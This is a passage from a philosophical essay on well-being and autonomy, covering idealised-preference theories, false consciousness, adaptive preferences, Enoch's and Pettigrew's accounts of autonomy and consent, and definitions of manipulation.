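Rosati also asks why a person should care what her adviser wants. The adviser must be able to empathise with people to understand how much it hurts them to have their faults pointed out. In Norlin's account, someone who lacks empathy may be no more moved by this adviser's wishes than a person who hates chocolate would be by the wishes of an imaginary self who loves it. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, responds by treating a person's ideals as part of her motivation. This gives a tactless man a reason of his own to listen only if he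 wishes he were kinder.

### The form and order of the facts

Even an adviser with unlimited capacity has to take in the facts in some form, and Velleman asks which presentation counts. Ana could learn about the community's evening prayers from a table of attendance figures, a film, or a former member's letter about how lonely they made him. All three could be accurate and still leave her with different desires. In the previous section's hospital case, the doctor could sway Thomas either way by changing his emphasis, without saying anything false. Asking for the most vivid presentation does not settle which one counts, since the film and the letter may be equally vivid.

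The order of learning may matter too. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) notes that people's values in ordinary life depend heavily on whom they meet and what they read first, and that this could remain true of someone who eventually learned everything. Suppose two advisers learn the same information in different orders. One studies Ana's career first and comes to see the community as an escape from responsibility. The other studies the community first and comes to see the career as vanity.

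We could count only the verdicts that the person would reach under every reasonable order and presentation of the information. This would still give a verdict against the doomed marriage, because hardly any accurate account of it would make the woman want it. This test would probably not settle Ana's case.

### A damaged sense of self

The philosopher Susan Babbitt thinks that information can fail for a deeper reason. Oppression may shape people's preferences in ways that deny or diminish their interest in their own flourishing. If a woman has learned from childhood that her ambitions do not matter, she could know everything about a career, imagine it vividly, reason without error and still not want it for herself, because she lacks the sense of self that would make those facts count in its favour.

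An idealiser could answer that dwelling on how she acquired this attitude might weaken it, as in Brandt's therapy. Sometimes it probably would, but that depends on her psychology, and Babbitt's objection concerns the people for whom it does not. The idealiser could also stipulate that the informed self has a healthy sense of her own worth. This gives the answer Babbitt wants, but it relies on a view of what a healthy self is like that does not come from the woman's own desires.

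### Carlsmith's argument about choosing a procedure

Carlsmith had treated a version of the idealising view as his best guess about the nature of value, but he worries that "ideal conditions" can mean many things and that choosing among them already expresses values. He imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. He now thinks of the book as brainwashing, but after reading it he would say that it had shown him a more compelling way to live. To apply the idealising view to him, someone has to decide whether his ideal self has read the novel.

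An idealiser of this kind holds that the procedure's output makes something valuable for the person, so we can't choose a procedure by how likely it is to find an independent truth about value. Carlsmith considers three other ways to choose.

Full information, though seemingly neutral, cannot replace input from the person's own attitudes. It does not determine how she should resolve a conflict between two things she wants for their own sake, or how much weight she should give a principle that clashes with her intuitions. Idealisers often add empathy, vivid imagination or a calm frame of mind. Each addition favours one sort of judge over another, and the facts do not establish why calm judgement should be better than passionate judgement.

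We might use the procedure for reflection that the person currently favours. But she may be torn between several, and it would be odd to treat her view of good reflection as beyond criticism when the purpose was to allow for her being mistaken. Some people, for example, would choose to fix their beliefs early and never hear the other side.

Or we might use the procedure she would favour once idealised, but we would first have to choose how to idealise her. Requiring that the idealised person endorse the procedure that produced her rules out very few procedures. Carlsmith points out that anyone who could brainwash him into wanting as many paperclips as possible could probably also make him see the brainwashing as enlightenment.

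He still thinks people can be wrong about what to value. Different idealisation procedures may converge, and even if they do not, hardly any plausible idealised version of him would want to spend his resources on eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake. Where idealised selves disagree, he suggests treating them as possible advisers, whom a person can trust to different degrees and who have no authority over her unless she gives it to them.

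We can still use the idealising standard to rule things out, but the argument undermines the hope that it could decide neutrally between Ana's two selves. Her earlier self might trust solitary reflection on the evidence, while her later self might trust prayer with others. Each procedure could support the view of the self who chose it.

### The circle between ideal conditions and manipulation

Using idealised preferences to define manipulation as well would be circular. On such a definition, the member manipulates Ana if he moves her away from what she would want in ideal conditions. Those conditions have to exclude manipulation, because nobody would trust her answer if he could flatter her and keep her awake for three nights before asking what she wanted. So we would already need to know what manipulation is to describe the conditions that define it.

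The egoist novel shows that requiring full information does not remove the circularity. Carlsmith considers distrusting any persuasion that would have worked whatever its content, a test that does not mention manipulation. This test counts against an orator who could convince his audience of anything. But it would also count against loving one's home town, since most people would have grown attached to a different town if they had grown up there. And it would miss the novel, which might work because of its content.

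Manipulation and idealised preferences cannot each be defined in terms of the other. A list of forbidden methods, such as lying, hiding relevant facts and depriving people of sleep, would break the circle because it relies on a judgement about methods that does not come from idealised preferences. Someone who already has an independent account of manipulation can use it to describe the ideal conditions and then ask what Ana would want in them.

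### Hypothetical consent

People often justify acting without someone's agreement by appealing to what she would want. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, gives the example of an unconscious patient who needs a blood transfusion. She has not consented, but she surely would have, and this seems to help make the treatment permissible. In another example, someone restrains a person who is about to cross an unstable bridge and cannot be warned in time because the two share no language.

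Enoch sets out two objections. The first is that consent is a power, and powers have their effects only when people use them. A runner who would have won in other conditions does not get the medal. The second is that the hypothetical consent adds nothing to the justification. The patient would consent because she wants to live and continue with the projects and relationships she cares about, and those reasons seem to justify the transfusion directly.

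His answer separates two concerns about autonomy. Sovereignty is a person's authority to decide what happens to her, and only actual consent respects it. Non-alienation means that what happens to her fits her own deep commitments, and hypothetical consent can be relevant to that. If the unconscious patient belonged to a faith that forbids transfusions, the doctor would have to consider what she would say, even if he thought her reasons were bad.

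The distinction limits what the member could claim on Ana's behalf. He might argue that she would have agreed to join if she had known what the community was like. If that agreement reflected her deepest commitments, the new life might not be alien to her. But Ana was conscious, so he could have asked her. If he lied to her, her hypothetical agreement would not give her back the decision he took from her. The argument is weaker still if she would have agreed only after acquiring the community's values, because she was not yet committed to them.

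### Correcting particular errors

Many of these difficulties come from requiring an ideal mind. A more modest idealisation corrects only particular errors and leaves the rest of the person as she is. Sobel notes that Bernard Williams, writing about reasons for action, required only that the person have no false beliefs. That would be enough to stop Gertrude from drinking the poisoned wine. David Lewis required accurate imagination but not complete information. Christian Tarsney's "semi-ideal" test for AI systems is a recent, similar proposal.

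Correcting errors in this way avoids Sobel's and Rosati's objections, since a person can learn that a cup contains poison without living every life. It also reduces Carlsmith's problem, because people with very different ideas of good reflection can agree that Gertrude should know what is in the cup, and she would presumably accept the correction herself. For Ana, correcting errors means telling her the truth about her savings and her employer's plans, perhaps arranging a month's stay in the community, and then seeing what she wants. If she joined only because of the lie about her job and would not have joined had she known the truth, the member moved her away from her corrected preference.

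But somebody still has to decide what counts as an error. Believing the lie counts, but it is less clear whether Ana is in error if she has never spoken to anyone who left the community, or if she has read an accurate but gloomy account of her profession. Babbitt's woman may have no particular false belief to correct. Even with every false belief corrected, Ana's earlier self might still prefer the career and her later self the community. If the remaining difference is in what the two selves want for its own sake, modest idealisation does not determine which of them is right.

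## Interests a person may not recognise: false consciousness and adaptive preferences

Oppression left Babbitt's woman unable to want a career for herself, however much she knew about it. An observer might say that the career would be good for her even though she does not favour it and would not if she were better informed. Marxists and other social critics make such claims when they speak of false consciousness, a mistaken view of her situation or interests that a person holds because of her social position and that helps to keep her in it. Since the 1980s, philosophers have also discussed adaptive preferences, which people form in response to narrow options. Ana could have both. If the community bars women from every position of authority, she may believe that women are unfit to lead, and she may rate her life there at 9 partly because she has stopped wanting what she cannot have.

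### From Engels to Lukes

Friedrich Engels wrote of "false consciousness" in an 1893 letter to the historian Franz Mehring. He was describing people who produce ideas, such as philosophers and legal theorists, rather than workers who misjudge their interests. Such a thinker believes that his ideas come from pure thought and does not know the motives that drive him, which Engels traced to economic conditions. He may make this mistake and still know what is good for him.

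Georg Lukács, a Hungarian philosopher, connected false consciousness with interests. In *History and Class Consciousness* (1923), he distinguished what workers actually think from the consciousness that a theorist can "impute" to their class, which is what they would think if they could grasp their situation, and the interests arising from it, in relation to society as a whole. The proposal resembles full-information theories of a person's good, but it starts from a class's place in the economy rather than an individual's psychology. Lukács also regarded the Communist party as the organised form of the imputed consciousness, so a worker had little standing to dispute the party's view of his interests.

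In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), the political theorist Steven Lukes argued that the powerful can shape what people want so that no grievance arises, as well as win open disputes and keep awkward issues off the agenda. To count this shaping as power over people, Lukes had to say that it worked against their "real interests", which he identified roughly with what they would choose if they were relatively free of that power. He later criticised himself for treating each person's interests as a single set, but he kept the idea of real interests. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, quotes the 2005 edition, in which Lukes finds "nothing inherently illiberal or paternalist" in talk of real interests and false consciousness, provided that theorists refine both notions.

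### Content, function and origin

In *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981), the philosopher Raymond Geuss points out that critics who call an outlook ideological may be objecting to its content, its social function or its origin. One of Enoch's examples can illustrate all three. A low-income Walmart employee believes that he lives in a land of unlimited opportunity, although nobody in his family has ever gone to college and probably nobody will. He bases his political choices on this belief.

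The content of the employee's outlook is defective if his belief in unlimited opportunity is false or confused. So is the content of someone's outlook if they mistake a social arrangement for a law of nature, or one group's interest for everyone's. A critic concerned with function would point out that people who believe in unlimited opportunity have less reason to object to low wages, so the belief helps keep wages low. As for its origin, the employee may hold the belief because people who profit from it have paid to spread it, and not because he has seen any evidence.

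An outlook can have one of these defects without the others. Suppose a factory owner pays for leaflets telling his workers that the machines are safe, to stop them from striking, and the machines are in fact safe. The workers' belief has a disreputable origin and serves the owner's purposes, but it is true. Learning who paid for the leaflets gives the workers a reason to inspect the machines, but an inspection might well confirm what they read. Showing that a belief sustains an institution is a criticism only if the institution is bad.

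### The charge, premise by premise

Another of Enoch's cases shows what a critic has to establish to support a charge of false consciousness. A young woman grows up in a highly conservative society where women commonly starve themselves so that their husbands and sons can eat much more than they need. She does the same, and prefers to. A critic might argue as follows.

1. She believes that a good wife should go hungry for her family, and she wants to live by this belief.
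2. She has this outlook because of her position as a woman in that society, and not because she has good grounds for it.
3. The outlook helps to sustain the arrangements under which she lives.
4. Those arrangements are against her interests.
5. She does not recognise that they are.
6. So she is mistaken about her interests, and influence that corrected the mistake could benefit her.

Interviews, history and comparison with other societies can supply evidence for the first three premises, although it may be hard to collect. The fourth requires a standard of interest. If a woman's interests consist in getting what she currently wants, and she wants to go without food, the critic would have to show that hunger frustrates something else she wants, such as living to see her grandchildren. On an objective list theory that includes health, the premise is easy to defend. Her malnutrition is probably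 bad for her on most theories of well-being, because illness brings pain and interferes with almost any aim. In Ana's case, the answer might well depend on the theory.

The word "interest" can hide how much the fourth premise claims. McCoy (2014), in *"False Consciousness" and Democracy*, distinguishes having a stake in something from benefiting by it. The residents of Cleveland have a stake in the next mayoral election even if they don't know it is taking place. The claim that voting for the Democrat would be in their interest is much larger. A claim that someone needs a thing is also incomplete until we know what she needs it for. Children need calcium for healthy bones, whose value few people dispute. But a critic who says that Ana needs a liberal education to choose her own way of life has to defend the value of choosing one's own way of life.

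A critic can be right about one of a person's interests without showing that she is acting against her interests overall. McCoy borrows the philosopher Joel Feinberg's example of a professor whose research trip to Europe would advance his career but strain his family. Whether he goes or stays, he sets back something that matters to him. A worker who votes for a party because it shares his religion, though it will cut his benefits, may have made a similar trade-off. To say that he voted against his interests, a critic has to weigh the benefits against the religion on his behalf. A person's interests also depend on her projects. Eating 4,000 calories a day would harm most people, but a professional cyclist may need that much, only because she took up the sport.

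The charge that a person fails to recognise her interests is easier to support when she fails by her own settled aims. McCoy gives the example of someone who wants a political career and is mistaken about how to get one. If the Walmart employee wants above all to send his children to college and votes to abolish the grants that would pay for it, the critic can judge his vote by that aim, without a list of objective goods. But the critic cannot use a person's aims as the standard when she thinks the aims themselves are mistaken.

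### The case for objective interests

In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum defends a standard that does not depend on what people currently want. She lists ten central capabilities, things that people should have a real opportunity to do or be, such as living a life of normal length, being adequately nourished, being safe from violence, using one's imagination and taking part in political decisions. If we measured how well women were doing by how satisfied they were, a society could improve its score by teaching them to expect less. Lowering their expectations would not improve a score based on capabilities, because a woman who has stopped resenting her hunger is still malnourished.

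This is a considerable advantage when the influence being evaluated has changed a person's desires. Neither the community nor anyone else can change what counts as adequate food by changing what Ana wants to eat. Nussbaum also leaves room for choice, because her political goal is for people to have the capabilities, whatever they do with them. Someone who fasts for religious reasons, with plenty of food at home and nothing to fear from eating it, has the capability to be nourished. The self-starving woman may have the same food at home, but if eating it would bring punishment or disgrace, she lacks the opportunity the fasting person has.

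Nussbaum offers her list as a basis for what governments owe to citizens, not as a complete account of a good life. We could therefore use it to criticise a community that took members' savings and prevented them from leaving. But if Ana is healthy and safe and could return to her career whenever she liked, both of her lives might meet the list's requirements, and we could not use it to decide which was better for her. Claims about objective interests are strongest when they concern goods that people need for almost any life, and many charges of false consciousness go well beyond these goods.

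### Objections to the diagnosis

Critics of the concept complain that when the self-starving woman denies being mistaken about her interests, the theorist takes her denial as further proof that she is. He may be entitled to set the denial aside, because she would probably deny being mistaken whether or not she was, but for the same reason he cannot count it in his favour. He needs other evidence, such as her health or what happens to women who refuse to go hungry. If she comes to agree with him after he has spent months persuading her, her agreement is open to the self-confirmation objection, just as Ana's approval of the community is.

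A related complaint concerns the observer's authority. McCoy quotes the philosopher Michael Rosen, who asks what entitles such observers to assume that they occupy "the vantage-point of truth and enlightenment". The observer's own social position may explain his outlook, just as the other person's position explains hers. McCoy adds that treating disagreement as a delusion is especially objectionable in a democracy. This objection has a lot of force against someone who claims to know, from a person's class or sex alone, what she ought to want. It has less force against limited claims that other people can check, such as a nurse's judgement that a woman is malnourished, which does not require a general theory of history.

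The political scientist James C. Scott doubts that subordinate people have the outlook theorists ascribe to them. In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), he distinguishes what they say in front of the powerful from what they say among themselves. A tenant may bow to his landlord out of prudence and later mock him among friends, so an observer who sees only the bow will wrongly take it as agreement. Scott also distinguishes a "thick" theory of false consciousness, on which the oppressed accept the values that justify their position, from a "thin" theory, on which they only think their position is inevitable. He finds the thin theory more plausible but rejects both.

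In *On Voluntary Servitude* (1996), Rosen questions whether the survival of an unjust society shows that its members have false consciousness. They may fail to rebel because they cannot coordinate. Suppose a revolt by 600 of a village's 1,000 tenants would succeed, but a smaller revolt would end in prison for everyone who joined it. If no tenant knows how many others would join, all 1,000 may stay at home even though they understand their interests. Rosen also asks how a society's need for a belief could cause people to hold it, since the belief's usefulness to landlords does not explain how tenants come to believe it.

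Scott and Rosen show that quiet or obedient behaviour is weak evidence of what people believe. Their arguments don't rule out that some people accept a subordinate position wholeheartedly. To tell whether the self-starving woman does, we would need to know how she talks when her husband is away and what she does when she could eat unseen.

### Would the belief survive its history?

Bernard Williams, building on Geuss, proposed a test that reduces the critic's role. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), he asks whether people would give up a belief if they properly understood how they had come to hold it. Suppose villagers believe their landlord's family has a sacred right to rule because the priests have always taught this. They learn that the family appoints the priests, pays them and dismisses those who teach anything else. If the villagers would drop the belief on learning this, it fails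 the Geuss–Williams test. Williams was particularly concerned with cases like this, in which a power produces the acceptance that is supposed to justify it.

A belief that someone acquires from a person in authority can pass the test. A pupil who learns that the state pays her arithmetic teacher has no reason to give up arithmetic, because she can check the sums. The test also does not require a list of what is good for the villagers, because their own reaction to the history determines the result. If the member's word was Ana's only reason for believing that her employer was about to dismiss her, she would give up the belief once she learned that he had lied.

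The test is harder to apply to Ana's love of communal prayer. She might learn that the community deliberately kept new members busy and away from their old friends, yet be grateful because otherwise she would never have learned to pray. Enoch raises this kind of difficulty for a similar proposal by the philosopher John Christman, who asks whether a person would have endorsed a preference had she reflected on what caused it. If oppression has affected someone deeply enough, she may approve of both her preference and the upbringing that produced it. We could require her to reflect without the influence of that upbringing, but then we would have to describe the ideal conditions for her reflection, which raises the problems Carlsmith identified.

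We therefore learn more when a belief fails the test than when it passes. A villager who rejects the sacred right despite a lifetime of hearing it preached has probably found something wrong with his grounds for it. One who keeps it may have good grounds, or may have absorbed the preaching completely. The test does not measure his welfare in either case. Losing the belief might free him to demand a lower rent, or might only deprive him of a comfort.

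### The fox and the grapes

The literature on adaptive preferences is more concerned with desires than with beliefs. Its standard example is the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides he does not want them, which the social theorist Jon Elster discusses in *Sour Grapes* (1983). Elster reserves the term "adaptive preferences" for changes that happen without the person's awareness. He calls deliberate attempts to shape one's own desires "character planning", and thinks they are more compatible with autonomy. Ben Colburn's *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences* (2011) explains the difference in terms of covert influence, which works only while the person does not know about it. For example, the fox could hardly go on despising the grapes if he clearly understood that he despised them because they were too high.

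Many preferences that look adaptive are not. Enoch describes a teenager who would most like to be a composer, then a philosopher, and least of all a lawyer. She discovers that she lacks the talent to compose great music and chooses philosophy. If she still thinks composing would have been better, her ranking has not changed. Her preference is adaptive in an interesting sense only if she now prefers philosophy to composing, so that she would turn down a composer's career if she could suddenly have one. People can also adapt to a condition without coming to prefer it. Enoch mentions Peter Railton's report that people with permanent colostomies have greater well-being than they had expected, but would still prefer not to have one.

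The harm or loss that comes with an option can also explain an apparent change of preference. A fox who could reach the grapes only by risking a broken leg may sensibly leave them alone while admitting that they are sweet. Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, gives the example of a gay man in a deeply religious community. He may prefer the combination of a relationship with a woman and a place in the community to the combination of a relationship with a man and expulsion. But his preference is adaptive if he comes to prefer relationships with women regardless of how they affect his place in the community.

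This distinction matters for John Stuart Mill's discussion of Mormon polygamy, with which Enoch begins. A woman may become a man's third wife because she prefers that to remaining unmarried among people who despise unmarried women. She might choose a monogamous marriage, or a respected single life, if her community allowed her either. We can infer from her choice how she ranks the available options, but not that she accepts having so few. If a government forbade the marriage and changed nothing else, it would take away the best option she had.

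Enoch thinks that genuinely adaptive preferences are often irrational in one respect. Good reasons for wanting something usually concern the thing itself. The teenager might learn that philosophers earn a steadier income than composers. But if she comes to prefer philosophy because wanting to compose makes her miserable, her reason concerns the effects of having the desire, not whether philosophy is the better career. Similarly, a reward for believing that the number of stars is even would give her a reason to believe it, but no evidence that it is true. She may still be wise to adapt, and Enoch thinks that adapting is an important means of survival for some people living under oppression. He also argues that this irrationality does not make a preference any less the person's own.

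### Enoch's account of autonomy

Enoch returns to his distinction between sovereignty and non-alienation to explain when an adaptive preference does lack autonomy. Non-alienation means living by one's own deep commitments. The self-starving woman has the final say on how much she eats, so her sovereignty seems intact. Enoch asks whether her commitments are her own in the way that makes living by them valuable.

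One influential answer, from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, is to look for conflict within the person. Ted wanted a cigarette and wished he did not want it, so his craving was in one sense alien to him. But the self-starving woman may want to eat less, approve of that desire and have no desire that conflicts with it. On Frankfurt's approach she would then be fully autonomous. Enoch thinks this harmony makes her less autonomous, because it shows how thoroughly her society has formed her. A defender of Frankfurt could accept the result and say that no self remains in her that could object. Enoch would accept this bleak conclusion only if there were no alternative.

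Enoch gives three reasons to doubt that the content of her preference is what matters, even though starving oneself for the sake of well-fed men is plainly bad. First, if someone used unjust means to replace a person's bad preference with a good one, the new preference would still lack autonomy. Second, a preference with any content could be autonomous in the right circumstances. Enoch does not think that a woman would lack autonomy if she went hungry for her husband out of pure love, in a society that did not expect it of her. Third, our reaction to the original example depends heavily on its patriarchal setting, which suggests that we are responding to the history of her preference.

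Many philosophers have tried to separate good histories from bad ones in morally neutral terms. They might say that coercion and manipulation undermine autonomy and that most other influences do not. But it is not clear that anyone coerced or manipulated the self-starving woman, who may have grown up among people who took the custom for granted. Enoch also doubts that anyone can define coercion or manipulation without using moral notions. And even a complete list of harmful influences would not explain what they have in common.

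Enoch's own proposal is openly moral. A preference lacks the value of non-alienation if unjust conditions that violated the person's own rights shaped it in the appropriate way. The self-starving woman's society routinely wrongs her, and those wrongs shaped her preference. Enoch thinks that when she acts on it, she is more like a pawn in someone else's game than the author of her life. The fox is different because it is nobody's fault that the grapes are high. If he had been entitled to grapes within his reach and someone had moved them away, his new distaste for them would not be autonomous either.

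The phrase "in the appropriate way" excludes cases in which the injustice is only incidental. Enoch imagines that a kidnapper holds him for many years in a room that happens to contain a piano and not much else. He comes to love playing, and still loves it after his release. Without the kidnapping he might never have touched a piano, yet his love of it seems to be his own. Enoch suggests that the injustice of his confinement has nothing to do with why he came to enjoy playing, since a long and just stay in the same room might have had the same effect. He admits he cannot say exactly what makes a causal connection appropriate.

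Enoch adds that autonomy comes in degrees, and a preference is less autonomous when the injustice was more serious or did more to shape it. False beliefs or inner conflict may also make a preference less autonomous. A person can still make a preference her own, perhaps by endorsing it after she comes to understand the injustice behind it. On a demanding theory of justice, few people's preferences would be fully autonomous. Enoch accepts this as a sad but plausible conclusion about politics.

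### Why interference may still be wrong

We often have reason to leave people alone even when they choose badly, because we respect their living by their own commitments. On Enoch's account, this particular reason weakens and may disappear if injustice has implanted the commitment. He calls this consequence dangerous. His example is a friend who asks for help with a somewhat ill-conceived project. Ordinarily we have some reason to help, because we would be helping the friend write his own life story. We have less reason, or none, if he wants to carry out the project only because of injustices others have done him.

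The same applies to consent. Suppose someone lies to the music-loving teenager about her prospects as a composer, and she comes to prefer philosophy and lets you take her instruments. Enoch thinks her permission may not have the full force of consent, even if you were not the liar. Mill denied that the state could forcibly end Mormon polygamy, because the women had entered it voluntarily. Enoch criticises him for treating this as decisive without asking how they had come to want it.

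But removing one objection to interference does not give anyone a reason to interfere. Interventions often fail and can have serious downsides. Outsiders may be unable to tell a woman whose preferences have adapted from one who is making the best of bad options, and it might be wrong to make the inquiries needed to find out. The third wife can also insist that the decision is hers to make. Her sovereignty is still at stake even if non-alienation is not, and Enoch regards sovereignty as especially important in politics. A government can prevent the injustice and widen the options before anyone has to choose among them.

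### Pettigrew's counterexamples

Pettigrew agrees that the history of a preference matters more than its content. He cites Virginia Woolf's "Angel in the House", a charming and wholly unselfish woman who takes the leg when there is chicken and sits in any draught. We might find the same preferences strange but almost admirable in a man who came to them in a fairly equal society, after a balanced upbringing and some reflection. Hers trouble us because oppression produced them.

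Yet Pettigrew thinks oppression can also produce fully autonomous preferences. He imagines a gay man in a severely homophobic society who has always preferred to solve his problems alone. The man cannot end police intimidation or attacks in the street by himself, so he grudgingly joins a group of activists. Over time he comes to value working with them, and he would now choose to overturn the homophobia with them even if he could do it alone. His preference is adaptive, and oppression directly led to it, but Pettigrew hesitates to call it nonautonomous.

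In another of his cases, a society believes that men have an innate wisdom and never criticises or restrains them, even as boys. It gives girls plenty of freedom but corrects them when they are selfish, cruel or violent. The men grow up with bad values and the women with good ones. The society treats the women unjustly by regarding them as less capable of directing their own lives, but it would be odd to conclude that they lack autonomy because it taught them not to be cruel.

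Enoch could reply that the activist may have made the preference his own, since he knows exactly what drove him to the group and values it anyway. He could also reply that the women's case resembles the kidnapped pianist's, since the low opinion behind their upbringing wrongs them, but the correction improved their values, and a just society might also have given them that correction. These replies seem reasonable, but they rely on the least developed parts of Enoch's account. They also suggest that we need to know how injustice led to a preference, not only that it did.

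Pettigrew also objects that Enoch's account may be circular. He describes a society in which women's roles involve caring for others and men's roles reward pursuing their own interests. The women become moderately altruistic and the men moderately self-centred, and the roles satisfy both groups' preferences. Whether this society is oppressive seems to depend partly on whether the women's preferences are adaptive in the bad way. But on Enoch's account, that depends on whether the society is oppressive. Pettigrew worries that there may be no fact about either question.

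The circle does not affect every case. We can point to how food is distributed in the self-starving woman's society to show that it wrongs her, without first deciding whether her preference is autonomous. Enoch himself requires that the injustice be something other than the assault on autonomy it is supposed to explain. In Pettigrew's society, nobody is hungry, and the disputed roles may be the only possible injustice. To break the circle there, we would need a view of justice that does not depend on whether preferences are satisfied, and people who disagree about women's roles are likely to disagree about that view too.

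### How the preference formed

In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences*, a 2026 post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, Pettigrew argues that whether a preference formed under unjust pressure can support effective consent depends on exactly how the injustice produced it. Suppose someone offers a guest an ornament because she always wants other people to have what they want. If she became so altruistic because her family punished her whenever she sought anything for herself, it seems at least somewhat wrong for the guest to accept. If a patient consents to risky surgery because everything he has read, watched and heard at school has taught him that only a productive life has value, his consent also seems less than fully effective.

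Pettigrew contrasts them with Holt, who has never wanted children. Holt's society punishes childless people in many ways, and Holt's partner adds to the pressure, until Holt agrees to have a child while still not wanting one. Raising the child changes Holt's mind. Imaginative play, which had seemed dull and repetitive, now seems a way to bond with the child. Pettigrew thinks that if Holt later agrees to have a second child, this consent is fully effective, even though Holt would never have come to want children without the injustice.

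Holt's preference differs, he thinks, because it came from paying attention to the thing preferred. He compares Holt to a character of the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch, a mother-in-law who reflects carefully on a young woman she had thought vulgar and comes to see her as refreshingly simple. Extended contact with a child leaves a parent some freedom to decide what to make of it, whereas a person threatened with punishment for having the wrong preferences has much less. The surgical patient may have the freedom to think for himself, but his society has deprived him of the alternative ideas he would need.

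This explains why the kidnapped pianist's love of music seems his own, since he spent years attending to the piano and nobody told him what to feel about it. We could also ask whether Ana was free to find communal prayer tedious. If she was, and she took part every day, her love of it might be like Holt's love of parenthood. If members shunned anyone who admitted to boredom, she would be closer to the woman with the ornament. Many real communities probably allow some of this freedom and also apply some of this pressure, so the mechanism that formed a desire may be as hard to establish as the injustice.

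### What a bad origin shows about welfare

None of this shows that a person is worse off because of how she came by her preferences. The kidnapped pianist may get more joy from music than from anything he would otherwise have done, so a preference's defective origin is not sufficient to make a person worse off overall. Nor is it necessary, since the woman who starves herself out of pure love, in a society that did not expect it, is still malnourished even though nothing is wrong with how she formed her preference.

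The theories of well-being differ on whether a preference's origin matters. A hedonist would count a bad origin only if it affected how the person felt. Enoch suggests that for a desire theorist, much depends on what preferences are. If they are like itches, the reason to satisfy them is the same whatever caused them. If they are responses to reasons, their history may matter more, but then it is harder to see why a theory of well-being should appeal to preferences rather than directly to the reasons. He thinks origin is most clearly connected to well-being through autonomy. If living by one's own commitments makes a life better, a person who acts on a preference that injustice implanted misses that good. As with the lie to Ana, other goods could outweigh this loss.

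Some philosophers doubt that adaptation is a distinct problem for welfare. In *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2017), Dale Dorsey argues that being adaptive never explains what is wrong with a preference. If satisfying the self-starving woman's preference is bad for her, that is because of something else, such as what hunger does to her or how poorly the preference fits with what she values, which would be just as bad if the preference were not adaptive. Dorsey's argument is persuasive about welfare and compatible with Enoch's view that an unjust history can affect the force of someone's consent.

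Rosa Terlazzo argues in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* (2017) that a transformative experience can give someone an adaptive preference and change her so much that what she prefers really is better for her now than the alternatives would be. The preference can still be objectionable from the standpoint of her earlier self, who might have done better to undergo a different transformation. On this view, a community that barred women from authority could have changed Ana so much that a life without authority is now the best one available to her. Its influence could still have been bad for her if another community would have changed her just as deeply and left her with a better life.

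## Judging the method: manipulation and legitimate persuasion

People who disagree about whether Ana should have joined the community may still agree that nobody should have lied to her to get her to join. Perhaps we can judge influence by how it works, without settling what a good life is. A hedonist and a devout Catholic could then hold advertisers and governments to the same rules. This approach requires defining manipulation without relying on a standard of benefit.

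Defining manipulation as any influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion would include too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of dressing up for an interview. One smart outfit is poor evidence of what a candidate is like from day to day, so he is not influencing the interviewer by reason alone, but it would be odd to accuse him of manipulation. Philosophers have therefore looked for narrower definitions.

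### Four test cases

An advertiser flashes the words "Drink Coke" on a cinema screen too briefly for anyone to notice, and the audience buys more Coke. Subliminal advertising almost certainly works far less well than people think, but we can suppose this message works.

In *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, Barnhill describes a guilt trip. Janice has booked a holiday in Brazil, and her father, Mike, thinks she should save her money. He spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, and she feels so guilty that she cancels.

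The warning pictures on cigarette packets made Ted quit smoking. We can suppose he already knew that smoking causes disease, so he learned nothing new from the pictures.

A surgeon thinks her patient should have an operation that one patient in ten does not survive. She tells him that 90 per cent of patients survive, because some evidence suggests that people agree more readily when they hear this than when they hear that 10 per cent die.

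The philosopher Robert Noggle, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry and has his own theory of manipulation, treats the subliminal message as a clear case and notes that people commonly count guilt trips too. He thinks graphic warnings are not obviously manipulative and leaves open whether the surgeon's wording is manipulative.

### Hidden influence

The audience cannot resist the subliminal message because they don't know it is there. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, hold that manipulation is hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. In their account of online manipulation, the manipulator also exploits weaknesses in how the target makes decisions. The surgeon's wording probably counts as manipulation too. Her patient hears every word, but he is unlikely to notice that "survive" affects him differently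 from "die". Ted's warning does not count, since the pictures are in plain view and he knows why the government put them there.

This definition needs little or no standard of benefit. We can find out whether a viewer noticed the message without asking whether Coke is good for her.

The guilt trip is a harder case. Barnhill points out that Janice might be fully aware of what her father is doing and still feel guilty enough to cancel. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) makes the same objection about nagging and peer pressure. Some philosophers reply that manipulators hide their intentions, and Mike does hide his concern about money. But a child who nags his parents for an ice cream hides nothing. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) reports that Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum classify such open influence as either coercion or persuasion, though perhaps persuasion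 by bad reasons. This keeps their definition neutral, but anyone who criticises an open guilt trip then has to explain what makes its reasons bad.

### Faults, mistakes and pressure

In an influential 1996 paper, Noggle proposed that manipulators lead people away from certain ideals. As Werner explains these ideals, beliefs should be true and relevant to the matter at hand, desires should fit what the person believes she has reason to do, and emotions should draw her attention to whatever matters most. This trickery account extends the idea of deception from beliefs to desires and emotions. On this account, Mike tricks Janice into feeling more guilt than a holiday warrants, and the advertiser gives viewers a desire unrelated to what they think they have reason to drink.

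On this account, someone who moves a person closer to the ideals is not manipulating her, even if he uses non-rational means. Noggle calls this non-rational counselling, and his example is describing starving children so vividly that a listener gives their suffering its proper weight. Ted's warning would be another instance if his fear is in proportion to the danger. Whether the surgeon manipulates her patient depends on his state of mind beforehand. If he was about to refuse out of panic at the thought of dying, her wording may bring his fear closer to what the odds warrant. If he was already calm, it may make him take a serious risk too lightly.

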